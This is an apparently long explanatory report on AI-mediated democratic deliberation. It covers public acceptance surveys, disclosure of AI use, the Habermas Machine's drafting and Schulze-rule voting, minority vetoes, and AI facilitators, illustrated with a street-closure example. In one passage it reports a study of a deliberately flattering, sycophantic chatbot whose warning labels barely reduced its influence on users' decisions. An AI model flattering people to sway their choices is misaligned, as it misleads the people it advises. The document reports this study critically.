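In early 2026, the same researchers ran another experiment, reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026). They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about being contacted by either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, on behalf of a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. This time, using AI had no detectable effect on willingness to take part, and the estimates were precise enough to make a drop as large as the German one unlikely. But respondents found the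 AI version less acceptable, by 0.58 points out of 7 in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because talking to a campaign differs from deliberating with neighbours. But the second study suggests that attendance measures only part of the penalty, since residents might turn up as usual and still think less of the council for using AI.

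It also includes a hint that AI could bring in some people whom ordinary meetings put off. In Britain, using AI rather than human outreach had a more favourable effect on willingness to take part among respondents who tend to avoid political conversations. The American result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. A convenor who counts only the people an AI drives away could therefore overestimate the net loss of participants.

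### Expectation and experience

The German respondents judged one-sentence descriptions. People who have used AI mediation are often more positive. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements more than those of human mediators. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), participants tended to prefer discussions with an AI facilitator to those without one. At least three things could explain the difference.

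One is familiarity, since people may distrust AI in the abstract and relax as they get used to it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment in which people talked to an AI during various tasks, those who used AI tools at least weekly found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful than less frequent users did. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it often, so we can't conclude from this correlation that using AI makes people like it. In the German survey, AI experience reduced the penalty only slightly, by 0.03 points of willingness for each point on a seven-point scale of use. Someone at the top of that scale, and average in other respects, would still have a penalty of about 0.17. Experience made no difference to expected quality.

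Self-selection is another possibility. Experiments with working systems question people who agreed to take part, usually for money. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) paid 894 people to hold text discussions in groups of three, and told them before the first task that an AI facilitator would join. The researchers then asked whether participants expected the AI to make the discussion more productive, whether they would be comfortable with it and whether they were willing to have it there. The average attitude was 4.10 out of 5 in the first of two studies and 3.93 in the second. The German panel's average interest in deliberation, with humans or AI, was close to the midpoint of its scale. The comparison is rough because the questions and countries differ, but Liu and colleagues' participants clearly viewed the AI favourably on average.

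The third explanation is that the product turns out better than people expect. Liu and colleagues' results bear on this directly because they questioned the same people before and after. Participants were more comfortable with the facilitator than they had expected, by 0.22 points in the first study and 0.28 in the second, but productivity fell slightly short of their expectations, by 0.04 and 0.12 points. Their satisfaction afterwards was less than 0.1 points above their initial willingness to have an AI there. People who begin at 4 out of 5 have little room to become more enthusiastic, so a sceptical group might change more, in either direction.

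Some of this warming may have little to do with AI. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators who prepared people for a negotiation. Over the session, average trust rose by similar amounts for the AI mediator (from 2.80 to 3.47) and the human mediators (from 3.09 to 3.73). This is weak evidence, with 20 people in one condition and 18 in the other, but it would fit with people coming to trust a mediator once they have met them, whether AI or human.

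Self-selection probably explains much of the contrast. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment were already favourable before they saw the facilitator work, and their opinions then moved by less than a third of a point. Pleasant surprise also seems to contribute, at least to comfort, and familiarity has the weakest support of the three explanations. To settle this, researchers would have to send real invitations, some to AI-run and some to human-run deliberations, and count who accepts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest observing responses to an actual invitation.

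Until then, the council should not treat participants' satisfaction as evidence that the public accepts its methods. If 90% of participants approve of the AI, that could mean it worked well, or that the people who would have disapproved chose not to take part.

### Trials in Finland and Germany

Two recent trials used AI in organised deliberations rather than online panels. The researchers have described their designs, but results are not yet available for either trial.

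Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, describe a randomised experiment in Finland in spring 2026 with about 400 university students, who deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The experiment independently varies whether AI is used to help participants learn about the topic and whether it is used to bring together their different viewpoints. Participants complete surveys on their knowledge, attitudes and trust before and after the deliberation, and a final survey on what they thought of the discussion and its outcome.

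Separating the two uses should be informative, since the German respondents were wary of AI that aggregates opinions. The design has two drawbacks for a convenor applying the results. Students who oppose AI in universities may object to both the method and the subject, which would make their reactions hard to interpret. And if students are randomly assigned only after they agree to come, the convenor will learn little from the comparison about who stays away.

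The German trial took place in a citizens' assembly, a group of residents selected at random to study an issue and advise on it. The assembly discussed how to encourage democratic participation in a medium-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a chatbot that answered members' questions from information supplied by experts. Members could choose whether and when to use it. The researchers observed the assembly, surveyed members at three points and interviewed some of them.

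Blank told the University of Wuppertal that a reason for building the chatbot was that not everyone dares to ask experts a question in front of an audience. The British result on people who avoid political conversations raises the same hope. Because members chose whether to use the chatbot, differences between users and non-users may have existed before the trial. The trial could still show how an optional tool works in a real assembly and how many people choose not to use it. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Artificial intelligence and citizens' councils*, the wider project was due to run until October 2026, so findings may follow soon.

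### What a label changes

Because of the penalty, a convenor might recruit more residents by not mentioning the AI. But a council that gained acceptance this way would be relying on residents' ignorance and breaking Leventhal's rule against deceit. The evidence also suggests that openly labelling an AI does little harm once people are in a discussion.

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot named Alex compared the conversation with a list of arguments after two, five and eight minutes, and each time posted one that nobody had mentioned. In the second experiment, the researchers presented Alex as a moderator or as an ordinary participant, with or without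 the word "AI" in its display name.

Groups without the bot raised 15.4 different arguments on average, compared with 17.4 in groups where it was labelled "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 where it was labelled "Alex (AI Moderator)". The difference between the two labels was not statistically significant, though the AI label could still have slightly reduced the number of arguments.

In the second experiment, participants thought that the discussion represented people's views less well when a moderator bot took part, by 0.19 standard deviations with or without the AI label. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, the drop was 0.07 without the label and 0.15 with it, and only the second figure was statistically significant. People also felt that members had less chance to contribute, whether or not the bot was labeled. The bot's behavior seems to have bothered them more than knowing it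 was an AI, so a council that hid its AI might not avoid the complaint.

Disclosure also has limits as a safeguard. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a flattering chatbot that gave advice to 2,610 people. A plain statement that the system was an AI had no detectable effect compared with no label, possibly because people had already guessed. Warnings about its flattery reduced trust slightly, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. The study tested advice to individuals, not group mediation, but the council still shouldn't assume that residents can resist a biased draft because they have read a warning about it.

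The apparent harm from disclosure was much larger in a bargaining experiment, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026). In it, 2,234 people in the United States played a game in groups of three. The players divided 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. The screen identified each opponent as human or AI, although every player was human. In groups that mixed the two labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. Others offered them less and more often left them out of deals. The gap was £0.160 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.148 when they said it acted for a human, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

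These results concern AI players, not AI mediators. Players split the points, so giving an AI less leaves more for everyone else, but a system that drafts the residents' recommendation doesn't receive a share. Labeling a player as an AI also doesn't always have a negative effect. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people who thought one of their teammates was an AI rated their team's fairness and trustworthiness about the same as people with human teammates did.

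The bargaining result would matter if a resident sent an AI to argue for her. If the woman with the carer could not attend and an AI negotiated an exemption for her, her neighbours might offer it less than they would offer her, even if they knew whom it represented. A convenor who allows AI delegates should warn people of this risk.

### What to disclose, and when

The convenor should tell people about the AI in the invitation, while they can still refuse easily. If the council waits until the first meeting, a resident who objects must either go along with it or walk out in front of her neighbours. Those who stay may also wonder what else the council has left out. This advice rests more on principle than on evidence, since these experiments did not compare early and late disclosure. Convenors also face outside pressure to disclose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that rules in the United States,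 the European Union and Britain are moving towards compulsory disclosure of AI-generated political content.

"We use AI" is too vague. The German respondents minded some tasks more than others, and the experiments on who has the last word suggest that people mind AI less when humans decide. An invitation should therefore describe the job and its limits. The council might write:

> An AI system will read what you write and suggest wording for a joint recommendation. It has no vote. You can correct its summary of your views and ask for changes to the wording before the group votes. The council will make the final decision. A named member of staff is responsible for the process and can stop it. If you ask for a person to do this work instead, we will arrange it.

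Nobody has tested this wording, and it may not reduce the penalty. But it lets people refuse the actual process rather than a vaguer one they have imagined.

A longer notice can answer questions that the invitation has no room for. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), where people gave their views to an AI interviewer, participants wanted to know how its makers had built it and tested it for bias. Some worried that summaries would distort their meaning. One feared the AI might "change my words", and one wanted to check the summaries against transcripts. Others avoided sensitive subjects because they were unsure about anonymity. For the woman with the carer, the most important part of the notice may be who else can read her page and how long the council will keep it.

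The convenor can also change the arrangements it discloses. In a German pilot for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 83% of respondents said they would probably join a traditional survey panel, and 69% said they would probably join one that combined humans and AI. Respondents were more willing when the data were less sensitive, the AI had less autonomy and the pay was better. A council worried about recruitment could limit what the AI does, pay people for their time and describe those terms accurately.

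After the invitation, the council should disclose the AI again wherever residents encounter it. A draft should carry a note that an AI system wrote it and that staff edited it, if they did. Otherwise the shopkeeper may remember agreeing to something about AI weeks ago but not realise that an AI wrote the sentence he is objecting to.

### An alternative for people who refuse

An alternative for people who decline the AI is worth little if it gives them less influence. A resident who may only send a letter to the council instead has lost her vote on the recommendation and the chance to amend it. She would have good reason to think the council had punished her for refusing.

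The right alternative depends on why someone objects to the AI. Someone who prefers dealing with people may be content to talk to a staff member, who writes down her views and shows her the text before it goes into the system. That won't satisfy someone who distrusts AI, because the system would still determine how her views appear in the draft. She needs a human to write the draft. The convenor should ask people which option they want.

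For five residents, the simplest answer is to have a person draft for the whole group if anyone objects to the AI. A clerk can read five pages in an afternoon. This gives any one resident a veto over the tool, but the others lose only some speed and perhaps some quality in the wording. Leaving only the objector's page out of the system would be worse, because the first draft would omit her concerns and she would have to ask her neighbours to add them to a text that already looked finished.

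With several hundred participants, human drafting for everyone may cost too much. The convenor could instead run some groups with human drafters and facilitators, and give them the same question, information, time and standing in the final report as the AI-mediated groups. If there are enough places to randomly assign participants who have no preference between the two, the convenor will also learn whether the AI changes what groups recommend.

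Partial human control is another option. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform that requires a human to be involved in most AI interventions in live discussions. Its software flags possibly toxic contributions, and human supervisors decide whether and how to respond. This may reassure people who fear a machine acting unchecked, though not those who object to any machine reading their words.

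Finally, the convenor should count the people who refuse because of the AI and ask them one or two optional questions about their views on the issue. If seven of the street's shopkeepers declined and six of them oppose the closure, the council needs to know that before it treats a three-to-two vote as the street's view. It could then invite them to a session without AI, or hear from them separately, before it decides.

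## Having AI draft the group's statement

Once the residents have written their pages, someone has to turn them into a text that the group can vote on. The best-known AI system for doing this is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who by their account held that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

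The system works like a human mediator who meets each side separately and then proposes terms that everyone might accept. Members write to the system and judge what it writes, but never speak to each other.

### From private opinions to a shared text

Groups usually had five members and spent about fifteen minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They went through these steps:

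1. Each member had five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicted how each member would rank the sixteen candidates.
4. The system used those predictions as ballots in a simulated election and kept the winner. It repeated the process until it had several winners to show.
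5. The members rated and ranked these winners themselves. The statement with the best combined ranking became the first draft.
6. Each member privately wrote a critique of the first draft.
7. The system wrote new candidates from the opinions, the first draft and the critiques, and held new simulated elections. The members then ranked the revised statements.
8. Each member chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

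If the council's system worked this way, the five residents would vote only on statements that had already won a simulated election based on the system's predictions of their preferences. A lot therefore depends on how accurate those predictions are.

Google DeepMind trained the predicting model on rankings by earlier participants. For each member, the model gives every candidate a score, *r*. The gap between two scores corresponds to a probability:

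chance that the member prefers X to Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*X − *r*Y))

A gap of 2 means the model predicts an 88% chance that the member prefers X, while a gap of 0.1 means a 52% chance. But the simulated election uses each member's most likely ranking, so the 52% prediction counts as much as the 88% one.

In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues say that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. The drafting and predicting models were both versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. A current model would probably write better drafts, but it might not predict rankings better without special training. The researchers' small predicting model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer general model, mainly because they had trained it for the task. They made that comparison in 2024, so it may not hold for today's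 models.

### Choosing among near-identical drafts

A language model that writes sixteen statements from the same opinions will often write the same thing twice in slightly different words. Some voting rules handle this badly. Suppose that a street association has seven members. Statement A would close the street on weekdays, A2 is a near-copy of A, and C would keep the street open with a lower speed limit. The members rank them like this:

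| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A2 | C |
| 2 | A2 | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | A2 |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, C wins with three votes against two each for A and A2. But four of the seven members prefer either version of the closure to C. They lose because the system happened to write two versions of their preferred statement, which split their votes.

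Comparing the statements in pairs avoids this. A beats C by 4 to 3, and so does A2. A also beats A2 by 5 to 2, because the three members who favour C prefer A's wording. A therefore wins, as it would have without A2.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which relies on such comparisons. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) formally defines the relevant property, independence of clones. Roughly, if a set of copies replaces one option and every voter ranks the copies next to each other, the result between that option and the others does not change.

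Sometimes no statement beats all the others. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 21 voters and four options. Option a beats c by 14 to 7, c beats b by 15 to 6, and b beats a by 13 to 8, so these three form a cycle. Option d beats a and b but loses to c by 12 to 9. The Schulze rule resolves this by also comparing chains of victories, each rated by its narrowest win. In the chain from d to c, d beats b with 19 votes, b beats a with 13, and a beats c with 14, so the chain's strength is 13. This exceeds the 12 votes with which c beat d directly, and d wins the election.

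The method is sound, but few residents would work that out for themselves, and a resident who sees that c beat d by 12 to 9 may well think someone cheated. A council that uses the rule should be ready to show the comparisons.

No voting rule can correct a wrongly predicted ballot. In the seven-member example, the system might wrongly predict that one of the two members who put A first would rank C first, A second and A2 third. C would then beat both A and A2 by 4 to 3 and win the simulated election, although nobody had changed their mind.

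In a closely divided group, even a fairly accurate system will often make this kind of mistake. Suppose it correctly predicts whether a member prefers A or C 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the group actually prefers A by four to three, the simulated election will favour A over C only about 74% of the time. The members' own ranking offers some protection, since they see several winners and can choose the best, but they can't choose a statement that lost every simulated election.

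The errors may also fall mostly on the same people. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings. The shopkeeper, for example, could point out that the system had swapped his first and last choices. They also suggest asking a member for more detail when a prediction is uncertain, and using voting methods that account for the uncertainty. They have not tested these proposals.

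### AI drafts against human drafts

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each group as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly and rated them as better argued.

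The explainer *habermas machine*, on the forum LessWrong, calls these mediators untrained, which conflicts with the *Science* article. They were certainly not professionals, so the result can't show how the system would compare with an experienced clerk or mediator. The comparison also left out the critiques, an important part of the full procedure.

The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected participants' ratings. Participants still endorsed the AI's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length.

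The article says that participants knew an algorithm generated the group statements, but it doesn't say whether the researchers hid the authorship when they put an AI statement next to a human one. If members could see who wrote each statement, their feelings about AI may have lowered the AI's 56% share, as the AI penalty in the German survey would suggest, or raised it, if they assumed that a machine would be impartial. If the authorship was hidden, the result is a fairer test of the texts, but it doesn't show the council how residents will react to a draft labelled as AI-written.

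The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders found the AI's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. They also thought the AI's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion, which is some evidence that the AI was neutral, or at least appeared to be. But their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

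The article's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities that outside judges rated higher. This may refer to the result about the writer's own opinion. A council shouldn't tell its residents that outside judges found the AI's summaries fairer, because the judges found no difference on that specific question.

### What the critiques change

Members preferred the revised statement to the first draft in 64% to 68% of cases, across three sets of groups with 1,692 people in total. The researchers ran another experiment to test whether members preferred the later version simply because they had put more work into it. All 245 participants wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a system that was given the critiques and from one that was not. They ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

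This is some of the best evidence for the procedure, because an AI wrote both kinds of statement and everyone had made the same effort. What people wrote improved the text. Tessler and colleagues report that in surveys after the experiments, participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome. That is close to what one would recommend based on the research on voice, although people's impression of their influence can differ from their real influence.

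The critiques also seem to have helped minorities. To measure this, the researchers used a program that turns texts into numerical vectors. For each question, they drew a line between the vectors of a sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, then located every opinion and group statement along it. This let them estimate how far each member's opinion had shifted the group statement toward that member's position.

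Minorities made up 29% of the members of divided groups on average. In the first drafts, their opinions had a combined weight of 0.29, in proportion to their numbers. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36, a modest shift in favor of the people likely to lose. If the majority's opinions were all at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, the first draft would be at 0.71 and the revision at 0.64.

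The line measures how far a text leans for or against a proposal, but not the reasons it gives. A revised recommendation for the residents' street might lean further towards keeping it open because it mentions access for ambulances, and still leave out the shopkeeper's point about his customers. By this measure his side would have gained influence, but he would not find his own point in the text.

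An average can also hide groups in which the minority had no influence. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* and trace the problem to the Schulze rule, which lets even a slim majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement insulting a minority. If members see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Independence of clones, which protected the majority from vote-splitting in the seven-member example, here makes the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one. The protection is also fragile, because it strictly applies only when every voter treats the copies alike.

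Chooi and colleagues would give minorities a limited veto, based on an idea by the economist Hervé Moulin. Some members can jointly block a statement if there are enough others that all of them like better:

share of statements that they all prefer > 1 − their share of the group

The shopkeeper and the woman with the carer are two of the five residents, so to block a draft they would need to agree that more than 60% of the candidates are better, which means at least ten of the sixteen. A single resident would need to prefer more than 80%, or at least thirteen. The smaller a minority is, the lower it must rank a draft to be able to block it.

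A simple procedure always meets this standard. The system shows the five residents six drafts. Each resident in turn strikes out the remaining draft they like least, and the one left at the end becomes the recommendation. No resident ends up with their least favourite of the six, and everyone can see how the result was reached.

The veto depends on what the system writes. If twelve of sixteen drafts are minor variations on a weekday closure that the shopkeeper opposes, he and his neighbour won't find ten they prefer to any of those twelve. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They tested their approach on statements and preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. In those tests, the Schulze rule could pick statements that fell well short of the standard, but nobody knows how often that happens with real groups.

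Generating more candidate statements may not help either. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a simulation with a version of the Habermas Machine built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. On an egalitarian measure where lower is better, the statements averaged 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty, with no clear trend in between. A simpler method, picking the best of several drafts, scored better throughout. Language models supplied all the scores, so this is only a reason for caution.

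### Drafting for a thousand people

A group of five has little need for AI to draft its statement, because a person can easily read what five residents write. The Habermas Machine could be more useful for groups too large for a person to draft for, and it produces a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. But the researchers tested it only with groups of up to five.

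In a large group, a system that aims for wide endorsement might write a short, bland statement that offends nobody. With a thousand opinions, it would also be hard for anyone, including a council, to tell whether the system had invented some of them. Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the system would draft a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten resulting statements into one. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

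Drafting in stages, starting with a statement from each table, would be easier to check, but it could leave out the views of minorities who are spread thinly across the tables. Suppose 100 of 1,000 residents are small traders, with one at each table. If every table's statement omits the trader's point, it won't reach the second stage, even though 100 people made it. A council that works in stages should also search the original opinions for points that recur across tables.

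### How opinions moved

People's views on the questions changed too. Before and after each session, participants said whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers subtracted the percentage on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60.

This score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can add 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one member changing sides on one question in five. In the first set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

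Learning what others thought doesn't by itself explain the change, because agreement did not increase in a separate experiment where 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement. But the effect may not need AI. The researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The LessWrong explainer, which draws on the article's supplementary material, also reports that agreement rose about as much with human mediators.

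In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Opinion thus tended to shift towards the larger side, even though the statements gave minorities at least their proportional weight. The majority may have had the better arguments more often, or people in the minority may have given way once they saw they were outnumbered.

Some of the evidence counts against the idea that participants were pressured to change their views. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further in that direction, and participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. After each round, participants said 60% of the time that their view had not changed and 30% of the time that it had moved closer to the group's. But these are self-reports, and someone who has been nudged gently may not notice.

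The explainer describes a session on compulsory voting that shows how a drafter can influence a group without taking sides. In the winning statement, the drafter proposed that the government encourage voting without making it compulsory, an idea no participant had suggested. Four of the five participants came to agree that the government should not fine people who don't vote, while one still disagreed at the end. A good human mediator would also look for a compromise that nobody had thought of. But if the residents' system proposes a trial closure on Saturdays, the draft should label the idea as the system's, so that nobody thinks a neighbour suggested it.

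Finally, the researchers tried the system in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs such assemblies, recruited the participants to represent the British population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that assemblies normally hear. Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement rose again.

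On five of the nine questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker on the other three, where support for reaching net zero rose from 75% to 80%, for a higher minimum wage from 77% to 85%, and for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts, but groups that share a mediator may not reach their conclusions independently.

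### Endorsing a text and accepting a decision

All these results concern what people thought of a text or a policy question. The researchers measured endorsement by asking, "do you personally agree with this statement?", which measures agreement rather than perceived legitimacy. The shopkeeper could answer yes to a pleasantly worded statement and still reject the closure when the council puts up the bollards.

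Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement that doesn't fully match their own view because they think it came out of a fair process. Some participants may have done so, but a question about personal agreement can't distinguish them from those who simply liked the content. The study also doesn't test losers' consent, because participants discussed national policies over which they had no power, and nobody had to live with a result they had opposed.

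The 2026 essay says that the system should not produce binding policies on its own, and that its statements are proposals for people to criticise and then approve or reject. It also leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

The system relies on members writing what they believe, but a resident who expects it to look for a middle position has a reason to exaggerate. A shopkeeper who would settle for deliveries until ten, for example, might demand that the street stay open all day. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people could learn to manipulate the system with practice.

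Rankings give some protection against exaggeration, because a member who claims to hate a draft can only rank it last. But rankings also ignore how much people care. The woman's need for her carer counts for no more than a neighbour's mild preference for a quieter morning. A council can make up for this by asking members to explain what they would lose from the decision and passing their explanations on with the recommendation.

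### Trusting a machine because it seems objective

Participants might have liked the AI's statements partly because they thought a machine had no opinions. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people's trust in the system may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their point that different voting procedures can turn the same votes into very different group decisions. They add that changing the model's parameters would change which statements it selects.

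They are right about the design. On the seven members' ballots, C won under one rule and A under another, and in either case the association could truthfully have said that an impartial procedure chose the winner.

It is less clear that mistaken trust explains the results. It can't easily explain why people preferred statements that used their critiques, since an AI wrote both versions. It could explain some of the 56% to 44% advantage over human mediators if participants knew who had written each statement. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra points to a way to settle the question by testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they think a machine or a person wrote them. Sætra also worries that people who see AI as neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

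The 2026 essay discusses the opposite problem, that people may distrust algorithms even when they perform well. It recommends explaining how the system works, stressing that it follows democratic principles such as fairness, and letting people see and correct its predictions. Letting people correct predictions would help with both problems, because it gives them a way to find mistakes. But stressing the system's fairness could lead residents to accept a draft because they were told the system is fair, which is the kind of trust Cohen and Kugelberg worry about.

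The council would be more honest if it showed how much the choice of rule affected the result. If the Schulze rule and the veto procedure pick the same draft, that agreement gives residents a better reason to accept it than any assurance of neutrality. If they pick different drafts, residents should see both and choose between them. This would take longer and might reopen the argument, but otherwise the system would settle a real disagreement without anyone being told.

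### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández (2025) objects to the aim of the system as well as its workings. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as something deliberation must produce, so a discussion without an agreed text counts as a failure. On this reading, the system departs from Habermas's own view. He thought people should argue with a willingness to reach agreement but did not have to reach it, and that any result should remain open to challenge.

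The criticism has some force. The developers trained the system on what people endorsed and preferred, and its election always produces a winner. The residents could rank four drafts that they would all vote against, and the system would still return one as the group's statement.

In the essay, Tessler and colleagues answer this by distinguishing common ground from consensus, though they don't mention Palomo Hernández. A statement of common ground can record where people differ, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The street's statement might say that all five want slower traffic, that three want a weekday closure, and that two oppose it because of morning trade and a carer's access. The two who lost would find their reasons in the text, and the council would get a more accurate picture than from a polished compromise.

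The developers say their system can write statements that record disagreement, but they measured its success by endorsement and preference. A convenor who wants an honest record of disagreement has to ask for one, and should let members reject every draft.

Palomo Hernández also objects to how the researchers set the agenda for the experiments. A language model generated the questions from examples the researchers had written, and they then removed any that might provoke offensive comments. Participants had no say in what to discuss. But Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions isn't strictly part of the system. A council could let residents choose the question and use the same drafting procedure.

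The Habermas Machine combines rankings, which has the majoritarian problems that Chooi and colleagues describe, but it doesn't add up people's satisfaction. The further complaint that it defines fairness as maximising the group's total satisfaction better fits the earlier 2022 prototype, which could add up predicted levels of agreement.

### Members who never speak to each other

The most serious objection is that the members never exchange reasons. They write and rank alone, and Palomo Hernández argues that a process without argument between participants isn't deliberation. Participants in the experiments who changed their minds had read a statement that an algorithm predicted they would find acceptable, but no other member had defended a view to them or answered their questions.

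Sætra makes the related point that trust, empathy and respect can grow when people have to deal with someone who disagrees with them. The 2024 experiments did not measure whether members came to think better of each other, which could matter a lot on a street where the winners and losers will keep meeting. Three neighbours who have listened to the woman explain why she needs her carer might treat her differently afterwards, whatever the group recommends.

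Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may miss the chance to build relationships, but they say in their 2026 essay that people may also be more candid when nobody can judge them for their views. Participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process. The essay treats it as an open empirical question whether people need personal contact to accept a proposal in the long run. That seems right, but a council can't assume that personal contact is unnecessary.

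Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes the objection testable. People may rank a statement highly because they have worked through their differences, or because the AI found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Rankings look the same in both cases, so Flechtner calls the Habermas Machine's result "underdetermined". The experiment in which people only read each other's opinions shows that group statements had some additional effect, but not which kind.

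Flechtner proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a set of policies, before and after they deliberate. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings of the considerations are and how similar their policy rankings are. The index is then:

1 − 2 × the average gap between the two similarities

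If two residents have a similarity of 0.6 on the considerations and 0.5 on the policies, the gap is 0.1 and the index for that pair is 0.8. If their similarity on the policies is only 0.1, the gap is 0.5 and the index falls to 0. Two people can want opposite policies and still score well if their differences over policy reflect their differences over the considerations. A rise in the index after AI mediation would suggest that the members had done more than settle on agreeable wording.

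Flechtner's own experiments involved 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents, with no human members, so they don't show that the Habermas Machine fails this test. The agents discussed matters politely and gave reasons, but they began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and their scores on the index improved little. These results are a good argument against replacing the residents with simulated ones, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that drafts from what real residents wrote.

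Flechtner also doubts that language models can predict people's rankings on contested questions, citing a study of 54 general-purpose models. But the Habermas Machine's predicting model was trained specifically on human rankings and predicted them better than a general model did. Its accuracy is a fair concern, and a convenor can check it by comparing each member's predicted ranking with their real one.

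The lack of conversation is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the drafting method doesn't require members to stay apart. The residents could write privately and then meet to discuss the draft before they vote. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could use the system to write first drafts and edit them before the members see them. At the meeting, the shopkeeper could ask his neighbours what they would lose if the vans came until noon, and they would have to answer him.

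## Using AI to facilitate a live discussion

If the residents meet to discuss their draft, someone has to keep the conversation on the street closure, notice who has gone quiet and stop people from talking past each other. A council that can't send a clerk to every meeting may want to use an AI facilitator. Experiments with AI facilitators have mostly used short typed chats between strangers, so their results apply more directly to an online meeting than to five neighbours meeting in person.

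### How the system decides when to speak

A human chair can judge intuitively when to intervene, but an AI facilitator needs an explicit rule, which it usually applies every time somebody posts a message. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang et al., 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The program checks the chat every ten seconds. When it finds a new message, a language model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a challenge to an option that the group is settling on too fast. If the highest score is above 70, a language model writes that message. The program then checks the chat again, and if anyone has posted in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.

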